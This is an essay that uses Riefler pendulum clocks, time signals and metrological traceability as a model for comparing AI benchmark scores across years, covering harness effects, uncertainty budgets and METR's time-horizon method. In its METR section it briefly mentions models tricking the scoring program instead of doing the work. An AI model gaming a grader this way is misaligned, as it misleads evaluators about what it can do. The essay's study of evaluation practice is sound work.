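# Riefler clocks and traceability as a model for comparing AI capability scores over time

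## How a Riefler clock kept time, and how AI models are scored

Riefler clocks are precision pendulum clocks that the German engineer Sigmund Riefler (1847–1912) developed from 1889 and his family's firm, Clemens Riefler, made until 1965. In the first decades of the twentieth century, many observatories and standards laboratories used them to keep official time. Their keepers regularly compared the clocks with the stars and with one another, recorded each clock's error, and sent out time corrected for it. Metrologists, who study measurement, call a result traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons ties it to a stated reference, with each link adding to the uncertainty.

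People who measure AI face a similar problem. Developers release new models every few months and publish their scores on standard tests, and readers compare this year's scores with last year's as if only the models had changed. A set of tests kept the same for years might serve as a reference for AI scores, as the clocks did for time. The idea has no established literature, so its worth depends on how well the details of the two cases match.

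### How the clock worked

The pendulum sets the pace of a clock. The wheels count its swings and give it small pushes, because friction and air resistance would otherwise stop it. Riefler tried to keep everything that acts on the pendulum constant, including the push.

Riefler used a seconds pendulum, which takes one second to swing each way and is about 994 mm long. Its period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity, so a small proportional change in length changes the period by half that proportion. According to Huber's *The Engineer of Precision Time* (2019), a pendulum 0.002 mm too long makes the clock lose about 0.1 seconds a day. For the clock to keep within a hundredth of a second a day, the pendulum's length has to stay constant to about 0.0002 mm.

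Heat slows a pendulum clock by lengthening the pendulum's rod. A plain steel rod grows by about 11 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, enough to slow the clock by roughly half a second a day. In 1896 the physicist Charles Édouard Guillaume discovered a nickel-steel alloy, later known as invar, whose length hardly changes with temperature, and by 1897 Riefler had patented a pendulum that used it. The first rods kept changing length in small, unpredictable jerks, which Riefler cured by heat-treating them for 20 days in a special oven. Guillaume or the Imperial Institute of Physics in Berlin then measured how much each rod still expanded, and Riefler calculated the size of a short metal tube under the pendulum's weight to cancel the remaining expansion.

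In older precision clocks, a toothed wheel pushed the pendulum through an attached arm, so any change in friction or driving force reached the pendulum directly. Riefler sent the push through the suspension instead. His pendulum hangs from a thin strip of spring metal, and nothing touches the pendulum below that strip. The upper end of the strip sits in a heavy block that can rock on knife edges. Each time the pendulum passes its lowest point, it releases a wheel that tips the block slightly. This bends the strip a little more than the swing alone would, and the extra bend supplies the push for the next swing.

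Air also affects a clock's rate, because it both buoys the pendulum up and drags on it. By Huber's figures, a change of one part in a thousand in the weight of the surrounding air alters the rate by 0.01 seconds a day, so an ordinary two per cent change in barometric pressure would change an unprotected clock's rate by about 0.2 seconds a day. From 1895 Riefler put his best clocks in airtight cases at low pressure. The owner could fine-tune the clock without opening it by letting in or pumping out a little air, as Royal Museums Greenwich describes for a clock of 1905. Dudley Observatory's *Riefler Clock* describes how staff in Albany, New York, emptied the glass cylinder with a foot pump and bolted the clock to a stone pier anchored in the ground to protect it from vibration.

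A sealed clock is hard to wind by hand, and hand-winding disturbs a clock. In the electrically wound models, a small arm of about ten grams drives the wheels as it falls, and an electromagnet lifts it again every 30 to 40 seconds. The driving force therefore stays nearly constant and passes through far less gearing than the force of a conventional weight. The clock also has electrical contacts that close in time with the pendulum and send out a pulse each second. Other dials and recording instruments could follow these pulses from another room or another town. From 1907, the Weston Electrical Instrument Company used the pulses from its Riefler clock to control the speed of its factory generator, according to The Clockworks, which now owns the clock.

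Riefler clocks are usually said to have kept time to within a hundredth of a second, or 10 milliseconds, a day. By comparison, *A Walk Through Time*, a history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that Christiaan Huygens had brought the pendulum clock's error below 10 seconds a day in the seventeenth century, and that George Graham brought it to about one second in 1721. But 10 milliseconds describes the best of Riefler's clocks in good surroundings. The firm guaranteed its top model to between 10 and 30 milliseconds a day. Gould (1941), in *Testing of Timepieces*, credited the Riefler-type clock at the US National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, with about 20 milliseconds. Fewer than 15% of the firm's 635 clocks had the glass vacuum tank, according to the Halim Museum's *Regulator with Glass Vacuum Tank*.

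Riefler clocks cost 1,500 to 3,800 marks in 1906, and Huber compares the upper figure to the price of a family home. Most buyers were observatories and scientific institutes. The US Naval Observatory installed several, and the Belgian observatory at Uccle ran a system of 19 clocks with four Riefler tank clocks as its masters. According to Ingenium's *Clock*, the observatory at Saint John, New Brunswick, telegraphed time from its Riefler to railways and towns in eastern Canada. The Bureau of Standards bought one in 1904 and, according to NIST's *Second*, used it as the national standard of time interval until 1929, when a newer kind of pendulum clock replaced it. Greenwich never bought one, which Royal Museums Greenwich tentatively attributes to patriotism.

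### Error, rate and stability

For a clock used as a standard, running steadily matters far more than showing the right time. Three quantities make this distinction precise. A clock's error is how far it is from true time at a given moment. Its rate is how much it gains or loses in a day. Its change of rate is how much the rate differs from one day to the next. Instead of the error, the Bureau of Standards' *Measurement of Time and Tests of Timepieces* (1914) used the correction, which is the number of seconds to add to the reading to get true time. The correction is therefore positive for a slow clock, and a losing rate is also positive.

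Suppose an observatory sets two clocks exactly right and compares them with the stars at the same time each day. The figures are invented.

| Day | Clock A: correction (s) | Clock A: rate (s/day) | Clock B: correction (s) | Clock B: rate (s/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 4 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
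| 5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 6 | +3.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Clock A is an excellent standard and clock B is a poor one, even though on day 6 clock A is three seconds slow and clock B is exactly right. If clouds then cover the sky for a day, the astronomer can still get the time from clock A by adding 3.5 seconds to its reading. No such correction works for clock B. Its average rate is zero, but on a typical day it gains or loses more than 0.4 seconds, and nobody can predict which.

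The Bureau made the same point in its 1914 circular to watch owners who boasted of losing "only 1 second" in a month. It said such a record is of little value unless the readings on the days between are consistent, because large daily variations can cancel out. Its testers therefore judged a watch partly by what Gould calls the mean deviation of daily rate, which is the average difference between each day's rate and the average rate, ignoring signs. Clock A scores 0 and clock B scores 0.43. The mean deviation measures stability, meaning how little an instrument's behaviour changes over time, whether or not its readings are correct.

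A clock whose rate changes is still usable if the rate changes smoothly. The Bureau found that nearly all watches slow down gradually. If clock A lost 0.50 seconds on the first day and 0.01 seconds more each day after that, it would be 19.35 seconds slow after 30 days. Someone who assumed a constant loss of half a second a day would expect 15 seconds and be wrong by 4.35, but someone who had noticed the trend could predict the full 19.35. A standard is ruined when it changes in ways its keeper can neither predict nor detect. Riefler's firm tested each clock for months before delivery and recorded both its rate and how consistent that rate was.

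### Benchmarks, model versions and harnesses

The Bureau's successor, NIST, now also works on AI tests. In January 2026 one of its centres published draft guidance on scoring language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls such tests "a common measurement instrument" and says consistent practices for them are "only beginning to emerge".

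A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. NIST used the scores of 22 leading models on it and two other benchmarks in a separate statistical study. In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks the model gets right, so a model that answers 150 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly scores 75.8%. Other benchmarks require working software or a finished piece of research, which a second program, a person or another AI model has to judge.

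Each score is given to a model version, which is one particular trained model with its internal numerical settings fixed. When a developer trains the model further and releases the result, that is a new version, even if the name barely changes. The scores are meant to compare versions, so everything except the version is supposed to stay the same.

Much of that "everything else" is the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a model on a benchmark. The harness determines how the question is worded, whether the model sees worked examples first, how long it may work, and what counts as an answer. These choices can affect a score more than the ability being measured does. In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face looked into why LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, had such different scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. As Future AGI's *What is an eval harness* retells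 it, the same model got 48.8% under one harness, 63.7% under a second and 63.6% under a third. The harness with the low score compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the full answers, letter and text together. Of the other two, one compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D alone, and the other had the model write out a letter. A reader who saw 48.8% one year and 63.7% the next would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved by 15 points.

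The natural remedy is to freeze the harness, much as Riefler sealed his case, but a harness frozen in 2023 might treat every model identically and still underrate the newer ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always judging answers by the same criteria. It says that how evaluators obtain the answers should depend on what they want to know, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and hide what that model can do.

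Steady faults, on the other hand, do less harm to a benchmark than one might expect, and in this respect a benchmark does resemble clock A. Suppose a test has 200 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten. A model that would score 90% with a correct key will score about 85.5%, and one that would score 60% will score about 57%. Both scores are too low by the same known proportion, so the models stay in the same order. If someone then corrects the key, the test becomes more accurate, but the first model appears to gain 4.5 points without having changed.

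### Why scores from different years have to be comparable

None of this matters much to a buyer choosing between two models today, who can run both through the same harness this week and compare the scores. It becomes a problem for claims that span years, and a good deal now depends on those claims.

Some are commitments. Developers have published safety frameworks that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or chemical weapons. A developer that sets such a threshold has to apply it to models that do not exist yet. Plans to slow AI development at agreed points also require this. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on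 measurements of their models, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, but listed drawbacks of the main measurement proposed. With any measurement, a numerical limit set in 2026 will not constrain developers in 2028 if the number has come to mean something else.

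Other claims concern the speed of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses Anthropic's scores for its own models on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored about 153, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April, scored about 161. The earlier trend of 15.7 points a year would have given fewer than three points in those two months. The eight-point jump looks like a sharp acceleration and may well be one, but the graph would look the same if the scale had shifted by five points between the two measurements. Anthropic had also used internal benchmarks, so outsiders could not check its figures by comparing them directly with the public index.

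*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that models' abilities in AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. One response is to keep a reference suite, a benchmark or group of benchmarks that nobody alters, and to run every new model on it for as long as the suite remains usable. What would have to be true for such a suite to do for AI scores what Riefler's clocks did for time?

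## The chain from the stars to a watch on test

In 1914 the owner of a good watch could pay the Bureau of Standards in Washington five dollars to test it for 54 days. The testers compared the watch with the Bureau's Riefler clock and wrote down the difference. Their figures were worth paying for because the Bureau could connect them, through a series of comparisons, to stars that astronomers were timing at the Naval Observatory across the city. That connection made the figures traceable, in a strict sense that also applies to other kinds of measurement.

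### What makes a result traceable

The definition of traceability comes from the international vocabulary of metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes. It requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" between a measurement result and a stated reference, and each calibration must contribute to the uncertainty. NIST has adopted the definition as policy, and *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, explains it for the institute's customers.

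Calibration means comparing an instrument with a standard to find the correction its readings need. The uncertainty is a stated range of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the thing measured. Comparing two standards also counts as calibration if the purpose is to check one of them and, if necessary, correct it, according to a note in the JCGM vocabulary's entry on *metrological traceability*.

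Traceability is a property of a result, not of an instrument, a laboratory or an institution. A NIST calibration last year is not enough to make a clock's reading this morning traceable, because the owner also has to know how the clock has run since and how well he or she read the dial. Possolo and colleagues ask the provider of a result for a clear definition of the property measured, a full description of the measuring system, a value with its uncertainty, and a full specification of the reference at the time of the comparison. The provider also needs a routine for checking that the system and the reference were both in order. Under NIST's policy, the provider has to support the claim of traceability and the user has to judge whether it holds.

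A result can be traceable or accurate without being both. Clock B in the earlier example was exactly right on day 6, but only by luck. A traceable reading may be several seconds out, provided its stated uncertainty is that large. JCGM warns that traceability does not rule out mistakes either.

A traceable result can still be too uncertain for a given job. In the 1920s a time signal with an error of 0.03 seconds was accurate enough for ships and commerce, but oil prospectors, who used the same signals when measuring gravity, wanted to know the errors to a thousandth of a second.

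### From the stars to the noon signal

A 1926 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes how the Naval Observatory found the time and sent it out. On every clear night, one or two observers timed stars as they crossed the meridian, the north–south line that passes directly overhead. Their telescopes could swing north and south but not east and west, so the Earth's rotation carried each star through the field of view. As the star crossed each of a set of fine lines made of spider's web, the observer used a device to break an electric circuit. A recording instrument called a chronograph marked these breaks on a sheet of paper that also showed the beats of the standard clock. The staff measured the sheet to find the clock's reading when each star crossed the meridian, to a hundredth of a second, and calculated the averages to a thousandth.

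An almanac lists when each star should cross. Suppose it gives 14h 20m 31.40s for one star, and the clock read 14h 20m 28.15s when the star crossed. The clock's correction is then +3.25 seconds. If the correction from the next night's stars is +3.29 seconds, the clock is losing 0.04 seconds a day. The astronomers also had to allow for slight misalignment of the telescope and for some observers reacting a little earlier than others.

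The standard clocks were three Rieflers in an underground vault. Each stood on its own stone pier in a sealed glass case, at 84 °F (29 °C) and a little below normal air pressure. Instruments in the main office recorded the temperature, and a bell rang if conditions changed suddenly. The clocks kept sidereal time, which follows the stars and gains almost four minutes a day on ordinary solar time. With three clocks, the staff could notice if one began to stray.

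The staff never set these clocks right, but wrote down each clock's correction and applied it on paper. They did not open the cases or touch the clocks unless one showed signs of needing repair. Resetting a clock whose error is known gains nothing and may disturb its rate. The practice was older than the three Rieflers. Fawcett (1905), in *Distribution of Time Signals*, reported that the Observatory's earlier star clock, made by Frodsham, was "never literally set right". Even cleaning disturbed the Rieflers, which tended to speed up for about a year afterwards, by as much as a hundredth of a second a day, before they settled.

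Between clear nights, the Observatory had to predict each clock's correction. The staff could forecast a Riefler's rate to within about 0.01 seconds a day. If they misjudged it by that much and the sky stayed cloudy for five nights, the predicted correction would be wrong by 0.05 seconds. They therefore had to keep checking the clocks against the stars, however good the clocks were.

A second set of clocks sent out the signals, and the staff adjusted these directly, unlike the standards. In the half hour before each signal they compared a transmitting clock with the standards, then used a magnetic device on its pendulum to set it right. A sidereal clock gains about five seconds on a solar one in half an hour, so for each comparison the staff had to convert star time to civil time for that exact moment and add the standard clock's own correction. Because they did this just before the signal,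 the transmitting clock had little time to go wrong again.

The signals went out twice a day, in the five minutes before noon and before 10 p.m. Eastern time. A small toothed wheel in the transmitting clock controlled the circuit, and telegraph lines carried the pulses to naval radio stations, which sent a dash for each second. Only the start of each dash marked the time. The chronograph in Washington recorded the ticks of the standard clock, the ticks of the transmitting clock and the signal as it came back by radio, all on one sheet. This gave the Observatory a record of the signal as sent, which could differ slightly from the one it intended.

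The error of the signal seldom exceeded 0.03 seconds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. In 1914 the Bureau of Standards had put the average error below 0.05 seconds, with errors of 0.20 seconds very rare. Gould, writing for the Bureau in 1931, gave an average below 0.03 seconds for signals received directly but allowed for an occasional error of 0.20 seconds.

The signal also took time to travel. It returned to the Observatory by way of the Arlington station, just outside Washington, about 0.07 seconds after it left. The line to San Diego ran through thirteen relays, each adding a little delay, so the signal from that station was about half a second late. The Observatory measured the lag regularly at Arlington and Annapolis but only occasionally at the other stations.

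Every month it sent a table of corrections to anyone who wanted one, in the United States, Europe, South Africa or Australasia. The table gave the error of the signals to a thousandth of a second, along with their lag. In 1925 Canadian surveyors working as far north as the Great Slave Lake used special signals from San Diego, because those from Annapolis were too faint. In the field, a surveyor could work out an approximate longitude from a star sighting, a watch and the radio signal. He could calculate his exact position only once he was home and had the correction. At 60° north, the Earth's rotation carries the ground eastwards at about 230 metres a second, so an uncorrected lag of half a second would have put his position out by about 115 metres. The table completed the chain months after he had made the measurement, without changing the reading in his notebook.

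### From the signal to the watch

The Bureau of Standards received the signals by radio and compared them every day with its own Riefler, the clock that Gould credited with an accuracy of about 0.02 seconds a day.

The last comparison was between the clock and the watch. In 1914 the tester viewed the watch by telescope through the glass front of a constant-temperature room. He tapped a telegraph key as the second hand passed the 58-, 60- and 2-second marks. A chronograph recorded the taps alongside the beats of the Riefler, and the tester could get the watch's correction from the sheet to within 0.1 seconds. He used the same marks every day, so a slightly off-centre hand or unevenly spaced marks shifted every reading by the same amount and did not affect the daily rate.

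NIST calls the Bureau's Riefler a national standard, even though the clock took daily corrections from the Observatory. As Possolo and colleagues explain the term, a national standard is one that a national authority recognises as the basis for giving values to other standards of the same quantity. The title therefore depends on what people calibrate against the standard, which may get its own value from elsewhere. The Bureau's clock supplied the seconds and hours between the Observatory's signals, which showed whether those seconds added up to a correct day.

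Mass standards long worked in a similar way. The world's official kilogram, a metal cylinder near Paris, was used only once every 50 years, and working standards calibrated against it were used in between. The Riefler also stayed in use after losing its title in 1929. In 1941 Gould still described a clock of this type as the Bureau's standard for testing timepieces, and the Bureau compared it with the Observatory's signals every day.

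Most people got their time through a weaker chain. In many large cities, the telegraph office set a master clock by the noon signal, and that clock corrected subscribers' clocks every hour. In 1914 the Bureau of Standards objected to "misleading notices" that promised Observatory time hourly, since the Observatory sent it only twice a day. A master clock that lost four seconds a day would be two seconds slow by midnight, and so would every subscriber's clock it corrected. The Bureau advised people to check their watches against such clocks within an hour or two after the signal. The notices named the Observatory, but customers had no way to look up the error at, for example, nine in the evening. Possolo and colleagues make much the same complaint about the phrase "traceable to NIST", which they accept only as shorthand for a chain that leads to a particular standard.

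### Adding up the errors

Because each link has a stated error, it is possible to estimate how far the final result might be out. This calculation is an uncertainty budget. If the errors are independent, they will sometimes add up and sometimes partly cancel, so simply adding their sizes overstates the likely total. The usual method is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

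u = √(0.03² + 0.02² + 0.1²) = √0.0113 ≈ 0.11 seconds

| Source of error | Size (s) | Square (s²) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory's signal | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| Bureau's Riefler clock, over a day | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 4% |
| Reading the watch | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 88% |

Nearly all of the uncertainty came from reading the watch, which a man did using a telegraph key. A perfect signal would have cut the total only from 0.106 to 0.102 seconds, while halving the reading error would have cut it to 0.062. The Observatory and the Bureau therefore already had better clocks than they needed for testing watches.

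The budget is rough because its three figures come from documents of different years, between 1914 and 1931, and are not quite the same kind of number. The figure for the signal is an average in one document and a limit seldom exceeded in another, while the figure for reading the watch is an outer bound. The conclusion still holds, because using the 1914 figure of 0.05 seconds for the signal also gives a total of about 0.11 seconds.

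A daily rate is the difference between two corrections. If their errors are independent, its uncertainty is √2 times that of a single correction, or about 0.15 seconds. That was small enough to judge watches for the Bureau's best certificate, which required a mean deviation of daily rate of no more than 0.75 seconds.

The budget omits the San Diego lag, although at half a second it is larger than any error listed there, because a lag of known size is a correction that the user subtracts. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the lag varies and how recently someone measured it. If it was 0.50 seconds at the last check and varies by 0.02, only the 0.02 belongs in the budget. The two kinds of error need separate treatment because averaging reduces independent random errors but not a constant lag. The mean of 100 signals with independent random errors of 0.03 seconds has an error of about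 0.003 seconds, but if all 100 arrive half a second late, their mean is also half a second late. A jeweller in San Diego who didn't know about the relays could have listened to the signal every day for a year and kept his clock half a second slow.

If the signal is late by the same amount each day, he does not need to know the lag to find a watch's rate, because it cancels when he subtracts one day's correction from the next. The lag does not cancel for a surveyor working out a longitude. Whether a steady error matters therefore depends on the measurand, the quantity to be measured.

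### An AI score under the same definition

Suppose a developer announces that a new model scored 75.8% on GPQA-Diamond, answering 150 of 198 questions correctly. To check whether the score is traceable, a reader would need to know what the reference is, which documented calibrations connect the score to it, and how much uncertainty each calibration adds.

Capability has no unit in the International System of Units (SI), but that alone does not rule out traceability. In 2015 the committee that oversees international measurement accepted that some isotope measurements cannot yet be traced to the SI, and decided that laboratories should trace them to agreed reference materials instead. The Mohs hardness scale uses ten minerals, from talc to diamond, and a geologist places a specimen on it by finding which of them it scratches. Possolo and colleagues accept both the isotope materials and the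 Mohs minerals as references. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that everyone agreed on could also be a reference.

A benchmark score is a count, so their discussion of counting applies closely to it. Suppose a technician examines 100 white blood cells in a blood sample and finds that 63 are neutrophils. Calling the number 63 traceable to the number 1 is true but useless. The result depends on a standard for what a neutrophil is, such as a varied set of images with descriptions. It also needs an uncertainty, which they put at about 8 cells, because another smear from the same patient would give a slightly different count.

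For GPQA-Diamond, the standard for what to count is the answer key together with the rule for accepting an answer. A reader needs to know which version of each the developer used, and a benchmark's name often doesn't specify this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks. The figure was actually the accuracy on one part of one benchmark in that family, as it appears in a collection from the company Artificial Analysis.

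Their study offers the best evidence on the documentation behind AI scores. They built a system that gathers published results into one database and records which details each report leaves out. The database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one detail from a short list of those needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the list has only two entries: the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. For tests in which a model carries out a task in many steps, the list adds the harness, the plan for the evaluation and the limits on the model's work, and the plan and the limits were missing every time.

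Developers documented their own tests less well than outside parties did. Both had reported a score for only 180 pairs of model and benchmark, and for those pairs the developers' records contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second report to compare it with.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. These cases are few and probably unrepresentative. When they counted every pair with more than one reporting party, using a broader definition, the share was 7.2%. The threshold also makes no allowance for chance, so some of the differences may mean little. A setting left blank in the database may still be recorded in a developer's private logs or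 in a document that never reached the collection. But traceability requires documents that the user can assess, so a private log does not provide it.

The other gap is uncertainty, part of which is easy to estimate for the score of 75.8%. If the 198 questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.758 × 0.242 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. That is the right figure if the measurand is the model's ability to answer questions of this kind. If the measurand is its score on these exact 198 questions, as it would be for a reference suite that never changes, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The relevant uncertainty is then how much the score varies when the same model retakes the test. The two uncertainties can differ greatly, and readers can't tell from a bare percentage which one applies.

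The harness may matter more than either. The highest and lowest scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU were 15 points apart, five times the 3-point error calculated for GPQA-Diamond. An undocumented harness is like the relays on the San Diego line before anyone had measured them. Its error may be steady and easy to remove, but a reader who doesn't know its size has to treat all of it as uncertainty.

Better records would fix part of this. The Observatory left its standard clocks alone and published corrections. The keepers of a reference suite could likewise leave a faulty question in place and publish a dated notice that the answer key is wrong. Anyone who had kept a model's answer to each question, rather than only the percentage, could then recalculate an old score, as the surveyors did with their longitudes. One of the databases that Reuel and colleagues draw on already has a format for storing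 results for each question.

Even complete records would not calibrate a score. The watch was checked against a better clock, and that clock was checked against the signals and the stars. The usual AI score rests only on the developer's own run of the test. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting on AI safety, called for a metrology of AI risk. For capability scores, a modest start would be for a trusted body to designate one version of a benchmark, with one harness, as the reference. A laboratory could then calibrate its own harness by running the same model version through both harnesses and publishing the difference with its uncertainty. If LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with the reference harness, the harness on which it scored 48.8% would need a correction of +14.9 points.

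The comparison with clocks becomes difficult when the laboratory applies that correction to the next model. If the Bureau's Riefler was 0.04 seconds slow at noon, it was 0.04 seconds slow for every watch compared with it at noon. The same harness correction may not suit every model, because an awkward way of asking for answers could lower one model's score by 15 points and barely change another's. The laboratory would have to calibrate its harness with several models to see whether the corrections agreed. If three models needed corrections of 15, 9 and 3 points, the average would be 9, with a standard deviation of 6. A score corrected in this way could be traceable and still too uncertain to distinguish one year's models from the next year's.

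## What a scale is fixed to: the Earth's rotation and human working time

A chain of calibrations has to end at something that nobody calibrates. For a watch tested in Washington, that was the Earth's rotation. A chain of AI scores also needs an endpoint, which could be an agreed set of tests or something outside the tests.

### Definition, observation, clock and signal

In about 1910, the second was by definition 1/86,400 of a mean solar day. Astronomers realised that definition, or put it into practice, by timing stars. Riefler clocks kept the time between observations, and the telegraph signal distributed it. People sometimes call a clock like the Bureau's Riefler a "primary standard", which blurs the distinction between keeping time and defining, realising or distributing it.

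A fault in the signal or the clocks did not change the length of the second, which was defined by the Earth's rotation. If all three clocks in the Naval Observatory's vault had stopped, the astronomers could have found the time again from the stars on the next clear night. Levine (2016), in *The history of time and frequency from antiquity to the present day*, writes that under an astronomical definition a clock is only an "interpolator" between observations. Its keepers have to make its ticks add up to the observed day. In *Time Determination and Time Broadcast* (Hellweg, 1937), the Observatory's superintendent called the Earth "our best master clock" because it needs no winding, oiling or repair.

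The definition was partly a human choice. The time from one noon to the next on a sundial varies over the year because the Earth's orbit is an ellipse and its axis is tilted. Around the end of December, the solar day is almost 30 seconds longer than average. These differences accumulate, so by Levine's figures a sundial is about 14 minutes behind a steady clock in early February and 16 minutes ahead in early November. Astronomers therefore imagined a "mean sun" that moves along the equator at a constant speed, and defined the day by that. They calculated its position by timing stars. In 1925 they moved the start of the astronomical day from noon to midnight, which shifted their recorded times by 12 hours but didn't change the length of the second.

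Once astronomers had settled the definition, they could not control the results. Anyone with a suitable telescope and an almanac could check the Observatory's time. Clockmakers could not change the Earth's rotation to match their clocks, and they did not cause the slight unevenness later found in it.

### When an object defines the unit

Mass had no such outside reference. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. This cylinder both defined and realised the unit, while copies made of the same alloy were used to maintain the unit and distribute it to other countries.

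When metrologists compared the prototype with its official copies around 1990, they found that most of the copies had gained mass relative to it since the first comparisons, typically about 50 micrograms, or five parts in a hundred million. The copies might have picked up material from the air, or the prototype might have lost some, but weighing them against each other could show only the difference. Because the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, the copies had become heavier, and if the prototype had in fact lost material, the mass of every other object in kilograms had increased too.

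The definition also had to specify a cleaning procedure, because the metal prototype gained mass as dirt gathered on it and lost mass when it was cleaned. The international committee specified that a kilogram meant the prototype's mass just after washing by a set method.

A reference suite that defined capability by its own score would have the same weakness. Its harness would be part of the definition, just as the washing procedure was part of the kilogram's. If the answers leaked and the next model learned them, that model's capability would rise by definition, and five other benchmarks that showed no improvement would have to be counted as wrong. The kilogram worked for 130 years despite this weakness because the cylinders changed so little. A suite would need evidence of similar stability from a source other than its own scores.

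Even a perfectly stable suite might only rank models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that a small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a large gain in real capability, or the opposite. A rise from 40% to 50% need not equal a rise from 80% to 90%. The Mohs scale has the same limitation, because it shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. A ranking is enough for choosing a model, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed needs a scale with steps of known size. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for formal criteria to decide when numbers represent capability in this stronger sense. Until such criteria exist, he argues, what counts as capability depends on which operations and scales people choose to measure it with.

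### Checking a scale without knowing the true values

Nobody can check a model's score directly against its true capability. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang examined the same problem in the history of the thermometer. A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, and its maker needs a rule for converting height to temperature. To test the rule, the maker would already need to know the temperature, which would require a thermometer whose rule had been tested.

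The choice of liquid affected the readings. Suppose a maker marks freezing and boiling water as 0 and 100 on two thermometers and divides the space between into equal parts. When the mercury thermometer shows 50, the alcohol one shows about 44. Both are right at the two fixed points, and comparing them cannot establish that either is wrong in between.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he preferred air. Disagreement was enough to rule out a type of thermometer as a standard, though agreement did not prove that air thermometers were correct.

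Chang describes the longer history of temperature measurement as repeated correction. People first judged hot and cold by sensation, and trusted early instruments because they broadly agreed with it. The instruments proved more consistent than sensation, and people then used them to correct it. On this view, a first standard can be faulty as long as it is good enough to help build a better one.

Eran Tal, another philosopher of measurement, reaches a related conclusion in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011). Today's definition of the second describes an undisturbed atom at absolute zero, which no laboratory has. Each laboratory works out how far its own clock departs from that ideal and corrects for the difference. If clocks of different designs then agree within their stated uncertainties, the laboratories have good reason to trust them. The corrections depend on a detailed theory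 of what causes each clock's errors. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of how a test or a harness distorts a score, so they can copy Regnault's test more easily than the clock laboratories' corrections.

### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to fix AI scores to something outside the tests, in this case the time people need to do the same work. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

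METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. A program checks the result. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

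METR then runs the model six times on each task, with tools and instructions broadly like those the people had. Staff check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. To the remaining results they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A better model has a higher α, while β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6.

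| Human time | log₂ t | α − β log₂ t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

This invented model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 8 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. If a new version had an α of 4.8, its 50% horizon would double to 4 hours 16 minutes, and its success rate on tasks of about two hours would rise from 50% to 65%. On this curve, doubling the horizon means a moderate improvement at every task length.

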